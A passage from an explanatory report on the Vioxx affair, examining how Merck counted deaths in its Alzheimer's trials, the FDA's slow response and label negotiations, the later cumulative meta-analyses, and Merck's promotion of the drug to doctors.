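| Long for both | 14 and 8 | 21 and 9 | 35 and 17 | 2.08 (1.17 to 3.68) |

Only the combination that Merck sent gives an interval that includes 1. The top row's interval narrowly excludes 1, and two fewer deaths on Vioxx would bring its lower limit just below 1. That row uses the trial 091 deaths from the 2004 article, nine on Vioxx and two on placebo. Merck's 2005 briefing implies 12 and four, which would make the ratio 2.09 (1.09 to 4.03).

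Psaty and Kronmal found that the July report did not clearly explain how Merck had arrived at its counts, so a reviewer would have had trouble seeing that the two trials followed different rules. They present no evidence that anyone chose this combination of rules for its effect, and three months was the length of 091's withdrawal phase.

### The FDA's letter and Merck's answer

FDA reviewers still noticed the excess, and on 5 December 2001 the agency wrote to Merck about the deaths in 091, citing a p-value of 0.026. (If Vioxx made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 2.6% of the time.) The July figures of 14 and eight would give a p-value of about 0.2, so the reviewers had probably counted the deaths some other way. The agency also pointed to a trend towards more cardiovascular deaths. It asked whether the safety monitoring board and the ethics committees overseeing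 078 knew about the deaths, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing the trial.

Merck replied that there was no board. Each site had its own ethics committee, but Merck had not given the committees the data because it did not believe there was a safety issue. It described the differences as small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Staff at the sites and the Merck staff monitoring the trial were still blinded, and Merck saw no reason to change that.

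Merck pooled all three Alzheimer's trials in slides for an internal meeting on 6 November 2001, a month before the FDA wrote. The relative risk of death was 2.56 by intention-to-treat (p = 0.001) and 2.43 when Merck counted only deaths on the drug (p = 0.015). Chance was reasonable to consider, because a company that compares many outcomes across many trials will find some alarming differences that mean nothing, but neither result made it look likely.

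With no board, the only people who could compare the groups in 078 worked for Merck.

The trial went on for about two more years. In 2002 the participants consented again, to the extension, although Merck had not told the ethics committees about the April analysis. Another 20 people died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. Taken alone, that difference could easily be chance, but Psaty and Kronmal believe, probably rightly, that a monitoring board would have stopped the trial before most of those deaths. Boards sometimes wait when they see 21 deaths on the drug and nine on placebo, in case the gap closes, but this one would also have known that trial 091 had more deaths on Vioxx too and had shown no benefit.

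Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat deaths in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. On the day Psaty and Kronmal's article appeared, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Merck asking why it had taken two years to submit them and why trial 078 had no safety monitoring board. In the letter, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley says new reports buttress effort for greater transparency from drug makers* (2008), he said he was confident that the government would not have paid $1 billion for Vioxx if the FDA had known of the risk in 2001. This gives the agency too much credit, because although it lacked Merck's strongest analysis in 2001, it knew about an excess of deaths serious enough to question the ethics of an ongoing trial.

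### Merck's defence

Merck responded in a press statement that the allegation of misrepresenting the deaths was "just plain wrong" and that it had given the FDA complete mortality data. In a fuller reply in the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen, Merck accepted that more people had died on Vioxx than on placebo, but said it had disclosed the on-drug deaths in July 2001, told the FDA that off-drug data would follow with the final trial reports, and then sent them.

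That is a good answer to the claim that Merck hid the deaths altogether, but it doesn't explain why Merck held back an analysis it had finished three months before the July report. The word "complete" was also accurate only from 2003.

Merck also argued that a significant portion of the difference came from causes unrelated to the drug, including car accidents, poisonings, electrocutions and infections. If accidents accounted for most of the excess, chance would be a much better explanation, but Merck's reply gives no numbers. In his reanalysis of the final data, Kronmal found 57 deaths on Vioxx and 29 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 2.13 (1.36 to 3.33). Heart disease caused 21 of the deaths on Vioxx and six on placebo, a hazard ratio of 3.84 (1.54 to 9.51), and cancer caused 12 and 11. The remaining 24 and 12 deaths support Merck's argument a little, since it is hard to see how one drug could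 double deaths from such a mixed group of causes. Even so, heart disease accounts for 15 of the 28 extra deaths.

Merck's own figures for fatal clots are less striking. Outside experts confirmed 11 such deaths on Vioxx and five on placebo, counting only deaths during treatment or shortly after it. The label approved in 2002 included an interim count of these deaths, with eight on Vioxx and three on placebo.

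Merck also argued that no other Vioxx trial showed more deaths, so the Alzheimer's result was an anomaly. It cited APPROVe, the trial in people with bowel polyps that ended the drug's sale in 2004, where 13 patients died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. With so few deaths, the confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.5 to 2.4, which is compatible with a doubled risk. VIGOR had 22 deaths on Vioxx and 15 in the comparison group, which is hardly evidence against a risk either. According to Merck's 2005 briefing, most of its placebo-controlled data came from the Alzheimer's programme, so little other data could have shown such an effect.

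The figures that most weaken the chance explanation are in that briefing, and count only deaths on treatment or soon after. Merck reported 36 such deaths on Vioxx and 19 on placebo, or 2.1 and 1.0 per 100 patient-years, and called the rate on Vioxx "significantly higher". Merck now relied on the lack of any pattern in the causes of death.

Merck emphasized that its critics had worked for trial lawyers. Kronmal, the plaintiffs' paid expert, was still involved in Vioxx cases when the article appeared, but Psaty had taken no part in the litigation. The lawyers' role is a reason to be careful with Kronmal's classification of the causes of death, and to wonder what other documents might have shown. It matters less for the finding on total deaths, because Merck's statistician had found a higher hazard ratio than Kronmal did.

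### Should deaths after the last pill count?

Two later studies used the patient records to examine what Merck's counting rules had left out. One of them, *Under-reporting of cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib Alzheimer disease studies* (2012), covered all three trials. Merck had said that clot-related events in these trials were equally common on Vioxx and placebo, with a relative risk of 1.01 during treatment, and had criticized earlier analyses for using events that the adjudicators had not confirmed. The 2012 study counted only confirmed deaths, by intention-to-treat, and found that Vioxx more than tripled the risk of these deaths.

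Ross, Madigan, Konstam and colleagues looked at patients in trial 078 after they had stopped taking their pills. *Cardiovascular risk of rofecoxib persists after discontinuation* (BMJ, 2011) reports that 22 former Vioxx patients and six former placebo patients had a clot-related event (p = 0.02), and that 23 former Vioxx patients and nine former placebo patients died (p = 0.06). Konstam had earlier led a pooled analysis with five Merck employees that found no added heart risk compared with placebo.

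Merck raised a serious objection to counts like these in its 2005 briefing. It said that off-drug data on deaths in 078 existed for less than half the patients, 356 on Vioxx and 307 on placebo, and that the Vioxx patients had been off treatment for longer, a median of 29 weeks against 20. The first point is not very worrying, since a patient who takes the pills to the end has no off-drug period to record. The unequal time matters more. Multiplying patients by median weeks gives the Vioxx group about 1.7 times as much off-drug time. The 2005 article's 17 off-drug deaths on Vioxx and five on placebo therefore imply a death rate about twice as high, not more than three times, and chance could produce that difference. Eleven of the 17 also died more than 48 weeks after stopping, when it is harder to blame the drug.

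*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) describes how the APPROVe investigators at first followed patients for only 14 days after treatment, then extended the follow-up after stopping the trial early. According to 6abc's *Vioxx risk lingers after stopping drug*, the added risk in the year after treatment was about the same as during the trial. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist who had assisted plaintiffs, took this as a warning about the 14-day limit.

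Counting only on-treatment deaths is legitimate when a drug's harm ends soon after the last pill and doesn't make patients stop taking it. In 2001 nobody had shown that any harm Vioxx did to the heart would disappear within 14 days of the last pill. Vioxx patients in the Alzheimer's trials also spent less time on treatment, 1,677 patient-years against 1,891 on placebo, so a simple count of on-treatment deaths covered less time in which the drug could do harm.

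Intention-to-treat counting works badly when investigators lose track of people who stop treatment, or follow one group for longer than the other. Merck could fairly raise this objection to the final figures for 078, but it is a weak objection to the April 2001 memorandum, because the statistician had used hazard ratios, which allow for unequal follow-up, and few patients could have been off the drug for long by then. By July 2001 Merck had counted the deaths in 078 both ways and could have sent the FDA both counts.

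## When could the heart risk of Vioxx have been established, and why did the FDA not act sooner?

Merck sent the FDA its count of the Alzheimer's deaths in July 2001, more than two years after one of the agency's own reviewers first asked whether Vioxx caused blood clots. The FDA had taken the question to its outside advisers in February 2001, and it changed the label in April 2002. Merck, not the FDA, took the drug off the market in September 2004.

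### Before approval

Some of Merck's scientists were worried even earlier. In November 1996 they discussed whether patients on Vioxx would have more heart attacks than patients on older painkillers because the older drugs might protect the heart. Merck later gave much the same explanation for VIGOR. In 1998 Doug Watson, a Merck scientist, compared Vioxx patients with people in Merck's other studies who were taking no drug. Serious heart problems were 28% more common in men on Vioxx, which could have been due to chance, and more than twice as common in women, which probably wasn't. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who had given lectures sponsored by Merck, described documents about the 1996 discussion and Watson's analysis at a Senate Finance Committee hearing, published as *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). As far as he knew, Merck never made the analysis public. People in different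 studies can differ in age and health, so the analysis was little more than a reason to run a better study.

Merck applied for approval of Vioxx in November 1998 with eight arthritis trials. In the six-week studies, 12 of the 1,631 patients taking at least 12.5 mg of Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with one of the 412 on placebo. The rate was about three times as high on Vioxx, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 23. Maria Lourdes Villalba, the FDA's medical reviewer, wrote that the data could not show with complete certainty whether Vioxx raised the risk, and that "a larger database will be needed". The Pink Sheet Daily's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reports that the reviewers also had trouble with the mixture of doses and treatment lengths.

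Merck took reassurance from a comparison in which patients on Vioxx had clot-related events at 0.92 times the rate of patients on older painkillers (0.50 to 1.67). That result is reassuring only if the older painkillers are harmless to the heart, and nobody had tested most of them against placebo for long enough to know.

The FDA's advisers judged the balance of benefit and risk favourable in April 1999, and the agency approved Vioxx the next month, after a six-month priority review. Singh thought it should have waited, since doctors already had about 30 painkillers that worked as well. But at the time, one event on placebo was weak evidence for refusing a drug that might prevent bleeding ulcers, and VIGOR, which would supply a larger database, was already running. Psaty told the senators that if the FDA had had VIGOR's results by May 1999, it might not have approved Vioxx then, at least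 without further studies.

### The February 2001 meeting

Merck submitted the VIGOR results on 29 June 2000, and Li worked on the statistics until December. Targum, of the FDA's heart and kidney drug division, reviewed the heart data for the painkiller division. In her memorandum of 1 February 2001, she confirmed the excess of heart attacks.

Targum also saw a trend towards more of these events in two smaller Merck trials, 085 and 090. Both trials compared a lower dose of Vioxx with placebo and with nabumetone, another painkiller, so naproxen could not explain the trend. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, later told the Senate Finance Committee that, before the drug was approved, trial 090 had found nearly seven times as many heart attacks on Vioxx. Merck lists 090 among its post-marketing studies, which suggests that he had the date wrong. A sevenfold ratio in a small trial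 also depends on a handful of heart attacks, but the result still deserved attention as a second hint from a trial without naproxen.

The advisory committee met on 8 February to consider Merck's request for a milder stomach warning on the label, and it also had to consider the heart attacks. It recommended adding the heart findings to the label and studying the risk further, so Berman's argument that it sidestepped the heart risk seems harsh. One consultant proposed common wording for Vioxx and its rival Celebrex, according to The Pink Sheet's *COX-2 Class Labeling From Vioxx/Celebrex Data Proposed By FDA Consultant*. The FDA and Merck then took 14 months to agree on a label, and nobody completed a study designed to measure the heart risk.

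### Fourteen months to change a label

Until Congress gave it new powers in 2007, the FDA generally could not order a company to reword the label of a drug already on sale, or to run a new safety trial of it. It could propose wording and negotiate, and if that failed, it could start proceedings to withdraw the drug's approval, which meant offering the company a hearing. The internal FDA memorandum *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005) sets out the usual steps for Bextra, a similar painkiller made by Pfizer. The FDA would ask Pfizer to withdraw the drug voluntarily, then issue a notice of a hearing if it refused. Companies knew that threatening to withdraw a drug's approval was out of proportion to a dispute over a paragraph in its label.

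The FDA did have some leverage, though, because Merck wanted to add VIGOR's stomach results to the label and to sell Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis. The FDA approved both on 11 April 2002. In return, the label now described the heart attacks in VIGOR, advised caution in patients with narrowed heart arteries and recommended against taking 50 mg long term.

The label put the heart findings under "Precautions" rather than the more prominent "Warnings". A medical officer from the heart and kidney division, presumably Targum, had recommended a cardiovascular warning, and The Pink Sheet Daily's *FDA Memo Discussed Pulling Vioxx Based On HMO Study* notes that Senator Grassley later demanded to know why the FDA had not adopted it. The label also included interim results from the Alzheimer's trials, where clot-related events were no more common on Vioxx than on placebo. Merck suggested at a press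 conference the next day that these results tempered the precaution, as Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* (2002) reported.

Singh complained that the label left out trials 085 and 090 and the excess of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. It reported the fatal clots but not the total deaths. Sandra Kweder, speaking for the FDA at the Senate Finance Committee hearing, maintained that the label changes reflected "all that was known at the time" about the heart risk. They did include the most important finding, from VIGOR. But the FDA knew more than the label included. Four months before approving it, the agency had written to Merck about the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials and about a trend in cardiovascular deaths.

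Singh blamed the negotiations, because a company that disliked the FDA's wording could stall. Graham blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and he thought its staff were slow to admit a mistake. His own Office of Drug Safety could only try to persuade them. Weak legal powers probably explain much of the 14 months, but they can't explain the FDA's inaction in the summer of 2004, when, by Graham's account, senior FDA managers saw no outstanding safety problem with Vioxx.

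### The trial that nobody completed

Measuring the heart risk would have required a large but feasible trial. Suppose patients on the comparison drug have 0.5 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patient-years, close to the rate Merck later saw on placebo in people with bowel polyps. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk would need about 65 events, which would take roughly 8,700 patient-years. VIGOR had about 5,400 patient-years. Detecting a 50% increase would take about 190 events and 30,000 patient-years.

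Choosing a comparison drug was harder. People with painful arthritis will not take a placebo for a year, as Kweder pointed out, so a long placebo-controlled trial had to enrol people who didn't need a painkiller. A trial in arthritis patients would have to use another painkiller as the comparison, and that drug's own effect on the heart was uncertain. Such a trial was still feasible. The TARGET trial, for example, compared lumiracoxib, a drug of the same type as Vioxx, with naproxen and ibuprofen in about 18,000 patients for a year. Its main purpose was to measure stomach safety, but it also counted heart attacks and strokes.

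According to Singh, a study of 30,000 patients was announced in November 2001 and never began. He also cited a New York Times report on a slide prepared for Merck's senior executives, which included the sentence "At present, there is no compelling marketing need for such a study". The slide warned that the data would arrive too late for a critical period and that the implied message was "not favorable". Merck gave a different account in its 2005 briefing. It had considered a trial in arthritis patients and another in people with acute heart disease, rejected the second, and then settled on pooling three placebo-controlled trials that it was running or planning for other reasons:

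- APPROVe, in people who had had bowel polyps, already under way;
- VICTOR, in people with bowel cancer, started in 2002;
- ViP, in men at risk of prostate cancer, started in 2003.

Together these would have covered more than 25,000 people. Merck finished the protocol in October 2002 and discussed it with the FDA and the British regulator.

Using existing trials saved money and avoided giving arthritis patients a placebo. But ViP, by far the largest of the three, was a six-year study, so the full answer would not have come before 2009, ten years after Vioxx went on sale. Merck also argued that APPROVe and the Alzheimer's trials were each big enough to detect a risk as large as the difference in VIGOR. They may have been, but a much smaller risk matters when millions of people take the drug. The independent board that was supposed to monitor the three trials together never met.

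Kweder credited the eventual discovery of the heart risk to the FDA's vigilance "in requiring these long-term outcome trials". But APPROVe was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented polyps, and it began enrolling in February 2000, a month before anyone had VIGOR's results. She also told the senators that all the long-term trials had safety monitoring committees. Trial 078, on mild cognitive impairment, had none, and Merck had told the FDA so when the agency asked.

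### Evidence from outside Merck

In August 2001 Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol, cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic, published a review of the trials of Vioxx and Celebrex in JAMA. They found a higher heart attack rate among patients on Vioxx in VIGOR than among patients on placebo in older aspirin trials. The comparison was weak because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart disease. They mainly called for a trial designed to measure the heart risk, which the FDA's advisers had also requested in February.

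Other researchers used medical and prescription records. A large study in 2002 found about twice the risk of heart attacks on high-dose Vioxx, and another that year found no protective effect from naproxen. A 2003 study found no added risk on Vioxx. One published in March 2004 found more heart attacks on Vioxx than on Celebrex at both high and low doses. Kweder objected to such studies because people who take a new painkiller may smoke more, weigh more or have worse hearts to begin with. Records often don't show these differences, which alone could cause a modest rise in risk. These studies also covered people whom Merck's trials had excluded. In one study that Psaty described to the Senate Finance Committee, 42% of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease, and naproxen users in the community had heart attacks at about eight times the rate of those in VIGOR.

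Graham began the FDA's study with Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan, in 2001, and the agency paid part of the cost. His team identified 8,199 people who had had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, and matched each with four plan members of the same sex and birth year from the same region. They compared how many in each group had been taking each painkiller. Pharmacology Watch's *Linking COX-2 Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Event Risk* gives an odds ratio, which for uncommon events is close to a relative risk, of 3.15 (1.14 to 8.75) for Vioxx at more than 25 mg a day. For lower doses it was 1.29 (0.93 to 1.79), which could be due to chance. Graham told the Senate that the risk was 3.7 times as high with Vioxx as with Celebrex at high doses, and 1.5 times as high at low doses.

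Graham planned to present the results at a conference in France in August 2004 and conclude that nobody should use high-dose Vioxx. Managers objected. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested that he change the conclusion, since the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. Graham described this as pressure and said he was threatened with losing his place at the conference. According to Kweder, colleagues raised ordinary scientific questions and pointed out that the label already advised against using 50 mg for more than five days, and Graham revised his conclusions voluntarily. In both accounts, the wording became softer. That August the FDA also approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. On 22 September, Graham said, a senior manager called his study "a scientific rumor".

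### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck withdrew the drug eight days later because of results from the APPROVe trial, which tested whether Vioxx would prevent more polyps in people who had previously had benign bowel polyps. The trial randomly assigned 1,287 people to 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 to placebo, for up to three years. It excluded people taking aspirin at first, but after VIGOR it allowed them to make up as much as 20% of the patients.

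People on Vioxx had 1.08 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.48 for people on placebo, a relative risk of 2.25 (1.24 to 4.08). This time naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison was with placebo. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping the trial. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September, met officials the next day to tell them it was withdrawing Vioxx, and announced the decision on 30 September.

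Merck told doctors that the added risk began only after 18 months of treatment. This would explain why shorter placebo-controlled trials had appeared to show no added risk, and it implied that the many people who had taken Vioxx for a few weeks or months had not been harmed.

The 2005 article on APPROVe supported the claim that the risk appeared only after 18 months with a statistical test of whether the relative risk changed over time, which gave a p-value of 0.01. In 2006 the New England Journal of Medicine printed a correction. Merck's statisticians had run the test with time on an ordinary scale, although the article described a logarithmic one. On the logarithmic scale the p-value was 0.07, above the usual cut-off, and the authors withdrew the claim. The trial had too few early events to show whether the risk was there from the first day, but in VIGOR the event rates in the two groups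 had begun to diverge after one or two months.

Merck had seen a similar pattern in the final data from the Alzheimer's trials, from June 2003. Clot-related events were less common on Vioxx for the first 18 months and more common afterwards. Merck put this down to chance, because the overall rates were about equal and its other trials showed no such change. If the delayed effect was real, Merck had a sign of it more than a year before the withdrawal. If the earlier pattern was chance, the 18-month delay in APPROVe might have been chance too, and Merck should have been more cautious about telling doctors that short-term use was safe.

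### Two answers with hindsight

Two groups later reanalyzed the trials to find when the risk would have been visible. Both used cumulative meta-analysis, which pools the trials again each time new results come in. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) combined 18 trials in people with arthritis and similar conditions, and counted heart attacks. Joseph Ross and colleagues (2009) had access to Merck's patient records and combined 30 placebo-controlled trials with about 20,000 patients. They counted deaths from any cause as well as clot-related events.

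| Evidence up to | Jüni and colleagues: heart attacks, against any comparison drug or placebo | Ross and colleagues: clot-related events or deaths, against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
| June 2001 | | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |
| December 2001 | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) | |
| April 2002 | | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) |
| September 2004 | | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

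Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier, and asked why neither the company nor the regulators had kept a running total of the trial results. Merck had in fact kept one since September 2000 and sent updates to the FDA. But it analysed the trials comparing Vioxx with naproxen separately, including VIGOR, the largest of them, on the theory that naproxen protects the heart. The remaining trials showed no apparent heart risk.

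So the dispute depends on how much naproxen protects the heart. Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies and estimated that naproxen reduces heart attacks by about 14%. At that level of protection, a drug with no effect on heart attacks would show a relative risk of about 1.16 compared with naproxen, far below the 5 found in VIGOR. In their analysis of Vioxx trials, they also found no clear sign that the risk varied with the comparison drug (p = 0.41), though 52 heart attacks are too few to rule out a difference. VIGOR supplied nearly half of those 52, and the analysis left out the Alzheimer's trials, which included Merck's most reassuring data. The paper provides strong evidence against the naproxen explanation, but weaker evidence that Vioxx doubled the risk at ordinary doses.

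Ross's team avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. Six of these were unpublished and became public through lawsuits. According to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*, they accounted for 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe. Merck could have done this analysis in 2001, but researchers who relied on journals lacked the unpublished data.

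The June 2001 result is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.05 suggests, because someone who tests accumulating data at the 5% level at four evenly spaced points has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm when a drug is harmless. The December 2001 figure from Jüni and colleagues, with a p-value of 0.007, is stronger evidence. Both groups also chose their outcomes and trials after learning from APPROVe what to look for. Deaths from any cause include those from accidents and infections, which Merck's own total excluded, though it included deaths of unknown cause.

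A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". All of its authors were or had been consultants to people suing Merck. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the analysis, but it doesn't change the number of deaths in the trials.

Graham thought it was a mistake to demand statistical proof. If a drug counts as safe until someone shows with 95% certainty that it isn't, he told the Senate Finance Committee, many dangerous drugs will stay on sale, because the trials needed to show it are too large to run. He was right about the burden of proof, although he described the statistics imprecisely, since a p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean a 95% chance that a drug is dangerous. A warning on a label is a much less drastic step than a withdrawal, so it should require weaker evidence. By February 2001 the FDA had enough evidence to justify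 a prominent warning and to press hard for a proper trial.

Whether Vioxx should have been withdrawn is a closer question than Jüni and colleagues allowed, because counting heart attacks leaves out the bleeding ulcers that Vioxx prevented. In February 2005, the FDA's advisers, who had the APPROVe results, voted 17 to 15 that the balance of risks and benefits supported selling Vioxx in the United States, as Lincoln Daily News' *Arthritis sufferers may see relief with re-approval of Cox-2 pain relievers* (2005) reported.

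### How many people were harmed?

Graham gave the Senate two estimates of the extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. The lower one was nearly 28,000 (27,785, according to Berman), and the higher one was 88,000 to 139,000. He thought 30 to 40% of the people in the higher estimate had probably died, which would be about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on which study supplies the relative risk. They multiply the total years patients spent on the drug by their usual rate of heart attacks, and then by the added risk. Psaty gave a rate of 1.16 heart attacks per 100 patient-years among naproxen users in the community. At that rate, a million patient-years would bring 11,600 heart attacks even if Vioxx did no harm. A relative risk of 1.5 would add 5,800, the 2.25 from APPROVe would add 14,500, and the 5 from VIGOR would add 46,400.

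Graham based his lower estimate on the Kaiser study, which compared Vioxx with Celebrex, so the estimate is roughly the number of people who would have been spared if they had taken Celebrex instead. He called it extremely conservative, but it could also be too high, because hidden differences between patients can produce an increase as modest as the one seen at low doses. Jenkins and Seligman wrote that the FDA's advisers generally agreed that such studies could not settle whether such a modest increase was real, with the possible exception of the 50 mg dose.

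Graham took the risks for his higher estimate from VIGOR and APPROVe. Randomised trials are better evidence of cause, but VIGOR's relative risk was imprecise and came from an unusually high dose, and naproxen, the comparison drug, may have prevented a few heart attacks. APPROVe compared Vioxx with a placebo, while most people with arthritis would have replaced Vioxx with another painkiller. In 2005 Jenkins and Seligman concluded that the evidence was most consistent with a heart risk from the whole class of anti-inflammatory painkillers, old and new, and Graham's own data showed more heart attacks in people taking naproxen. If the older drugs also raise the risk, some of the people counted in his higher estimate would have had heart attacks even if they had taken another painkiller instead of Vioxx.

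## What did Merck tell doctors about the heart risk?

American pharmacies dispensed more than 100 million prescriptions for Vioxx, most of them after March 2000, when Merck announced the VIGOR results. The doctors who prescribed the drug had no access to Merck's trial files, and many relied on its sales staff for information about it. In 2005 the House Committee on Government Reform obtained over 20,000 pages of Merck's training manuals, sales bulletins and memoranda. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) summarises them for the committee's Democrats, whom Waxman led. It is one party's reading, and the committee had no comparable papers from Pfizer, which sold Vioxx's main rival, but it quotes Merck's instructions at length. Merck's witness, Dennis Erb, defended those instructions when he testified that May and did not deny them.

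### The Cardiovascular Card

On 28 April 2000, a month after the VIGOR announcement, Merck gave its sales staff a folded pamphlet, the Cardiovascular Card, to use when doctors asked about heart attacks. One panel listed death rates of 0.1 on Vioxx and 1.1 on older painkillers, and cardiovascular death rates of 0.1 and 0.8. A doctor would have gathered that patients on Vioxx were 11 times less likely to die, and eight times less likely to die of a heart attack or stroke. Another panel showed heart attacks less than half as common on Vioxx as on placebo, and about as common as on older painkillers.

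The death rates on Merck's card came from pooled trials that the company ran in people with osteoarthritis before Vioxx was approved. The card left out VIGOR, in which more patients had died on Vioxx than on naproxen. It also left out the number of deaths behind each rate and any statistical test.

The card omitted the number of deaths behind its 0.1 rate for Vioxx, but it can be roughly estimated. The card described its Vioxx data as 3,595 patient-years. If the rates are per 100 patient-years, 0.1 means between two and five deaths, allowing for rounding. But Waxman found that the conference abstract behind the card gave 3,595 as the number of patients, who had taken Vioxx for an average of five and a half months. That is only about 1,650 patient-years, so the rate would represent one or two deaths. A few more deaths would have removed most of Vioxx's advantage.

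The two panels are also hard to reconcile. If heart attacks were equally common on Vioxx and the older drugs, it is hard to see how Vioxx could have prevented seven out of eight cardiovascular deaths. The card also gave a cardiovascular death rate of zero on placebo, which by the same logic would make Vioxx deadlier than placebo. In May 2001 Merck told sales staff to recite the 0.1 and 0.8 figures to doctors. In August Jo Jerman, a Merck executive who seems to have read the figures more cautiously, told the staff by voicemail that cardiovascular death rates on Vioxx and older painkillers had been "similar".

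Before Vioxx was approved, Merck pooled these trials to argue that the drug was safe for the stomach, and FDA reviewers objected. They raised the problem again in February 2001, telling the agency's advisers they had "serious concerns" about combining studies of different lengths and doses, none of them large enough to detect a difference in serious clots. Fewer than 300 patients in the pooled trials had taken 50 mg for more than six months, while VIGOR had assigned about 4,000 people to that dose. No expert panel had adjudicated the heart attacks in the pooled trials. In 2005 an FDA medical reviewer told committee staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors death rates from these trials.

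The objection about dose is the weakest of these, since most patients took less than 50 mg and results at lower doses were relevant to them. The small number of deaths is a problem at any dose.

### "I cannot discuss the study with you"

On 8 February 2001, the FDA's advisers recommended that doctors be told about the heart attacks in VIGOR. The next day Merck sent its whole Vioxx sales force a bulletin telling them, in capital letters, not to bring up the advisory committee or VIGOR. If a doctor asked about the study, they were to reply that they could not discuss it because it was not in the label. They could offer to pass on a written question to Merck's medical department and could show the doctor the card, though apparently not leave it behind.

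Erb gave Merck's explanation at the hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Risk and Responsibility* (2005). He said that the company promoted its drugs according to the approved label, which did not yet include VIGOR, and that the card's data came from the trials that had supported approval. He said a board of one lawyer and two physicians had checked the card. He added that Merck had announced the VIGOR results in a press release within two weeks of learning them, presented them at scientific meetings, published them in a leading journal and answered about 123,000 requests for information from doctors.

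Merck did make VIGOR public, and an attentive doctor could have known about it. The argument that sales staff couldn't discuss the trial because it wasn't in the label is much weaker, since the card's pooled analysis wasn't in the label either. Merck asked the FDA to add the pooled data during the negotiations that ended in April 2002, and the agency refused because they were "not adequately informative". Merck's sales staff could therefore present an analysis from outside the label that favoured Vioxx, but could not discuss a larger and better trial that didn't. Waxman adds that FDA rules allowed them to discuss safety evidence that was missing from a label.

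Merck's written answers to doctors had the same slant. They described the pooled trials before VIGOR. In March 2001, one doctor received the card's table of death rates without the placebo column, which listed no cardiovascular deaths.

Michael Wilkes, who oversaw medical education at the University of California, Davis, told the same hearing that publication was not enough, because practising doctors "don't read the medical literature" and depend on sales staff. He was embarrassed to say so and may have exaggerated. But Merck spent as if visits to doctors mattered. It had more than 3,000 people selling Vioxx and offered them $2,000 bonuses for reaching market-share targets in 2000. It also bought records of what each doctor prescribed, and its training materials called doctors' worries about the drug "obstacles".

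Merck's sales approach changed little after the new label. The label stated that the significance of the heart findings was "unknown", and Merck told sales staff to point doctors to that sentence. In September 2003, when researchers funded by Merck were about to report more heart attacks on Vioxx than on Celebrex, Merck told its staff not to bring the study up and to quote the label if a doctor did. Graham, the FDA scientist behind the Kaiser study, told the Senate Finance Committee that the label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed high-dose Vioxx. The sales visits may be part of the reason, but Merck also spent more than $300 million advertising Vioxx directly to the public, and nobody has separated the two effects.

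### The FDA's warning letter

The FDA sent Merck a warning letter on 17 September 2001. It was the agency's third complaint about Vioxx promotion, after two milder letters in 1999. Worst Pills, Best Pills News' *Merck’s Promotion Of Its Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Crosses Legal Lines* (2001), an article in a consumer group's newsletter, quotes its main charge, that Merck had run a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR. The FDA objected to:

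- six audio conferences in June 2000, in which a doctor speaking for Merck played down the heart attacks and made unsupported claims about stomach safety;
- a press release of 22 May 2001 announcing that Vioxx had a favourable cardiovascular safety profile, which the FDA called "simply incomprehensible" in light of VIGOR;
- statements by sales staff at two pharmacists' meetings in June 2001.

The FDA also complained that the speaker had played down the danger of taking Vioxx with warfarin, a blood thinner. California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads* quotes the agency's comment on the theory that naproxen had protected the heart: "the situation is not at all clear". The FDA told Merck to stop the promotion and write to the health professionals who had been exposed to it.

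Merck replied that the audio conferences had broken company policy and that it no longer used the speaker, and it wrote to the doctors who had attended. Kenneth Frazier, Merck's general counsel, later told the trade publication Pink Sheet that the FDA's letter covered three separate activities and did not claim that Vioxx had caused the heart attacks. He was right about that, but the FDA's complaint was that Merck had presented an untested explanation as established, and Merck could have done that whether or not Vioxx had caused the heart attacks.

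None of the objections listed in the newsletter concerns the Cardiovascular Card, and Merck kept using it. That autumn the company began a sales campaign called Project Offense. Merck instructed staff to answer doctors' worries about heart risk by going through the entire card with them and then moving on to new data on pain relief.

A warning letter was also a weak sanction, because the FDA could not fine companies for misleading advertising and rarely prosecuted them. Merck wasn't the only offender. The FDA's list of its 2001 letters includes one from February warning Pharmacia about Celebrex.

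### Reprints and authors

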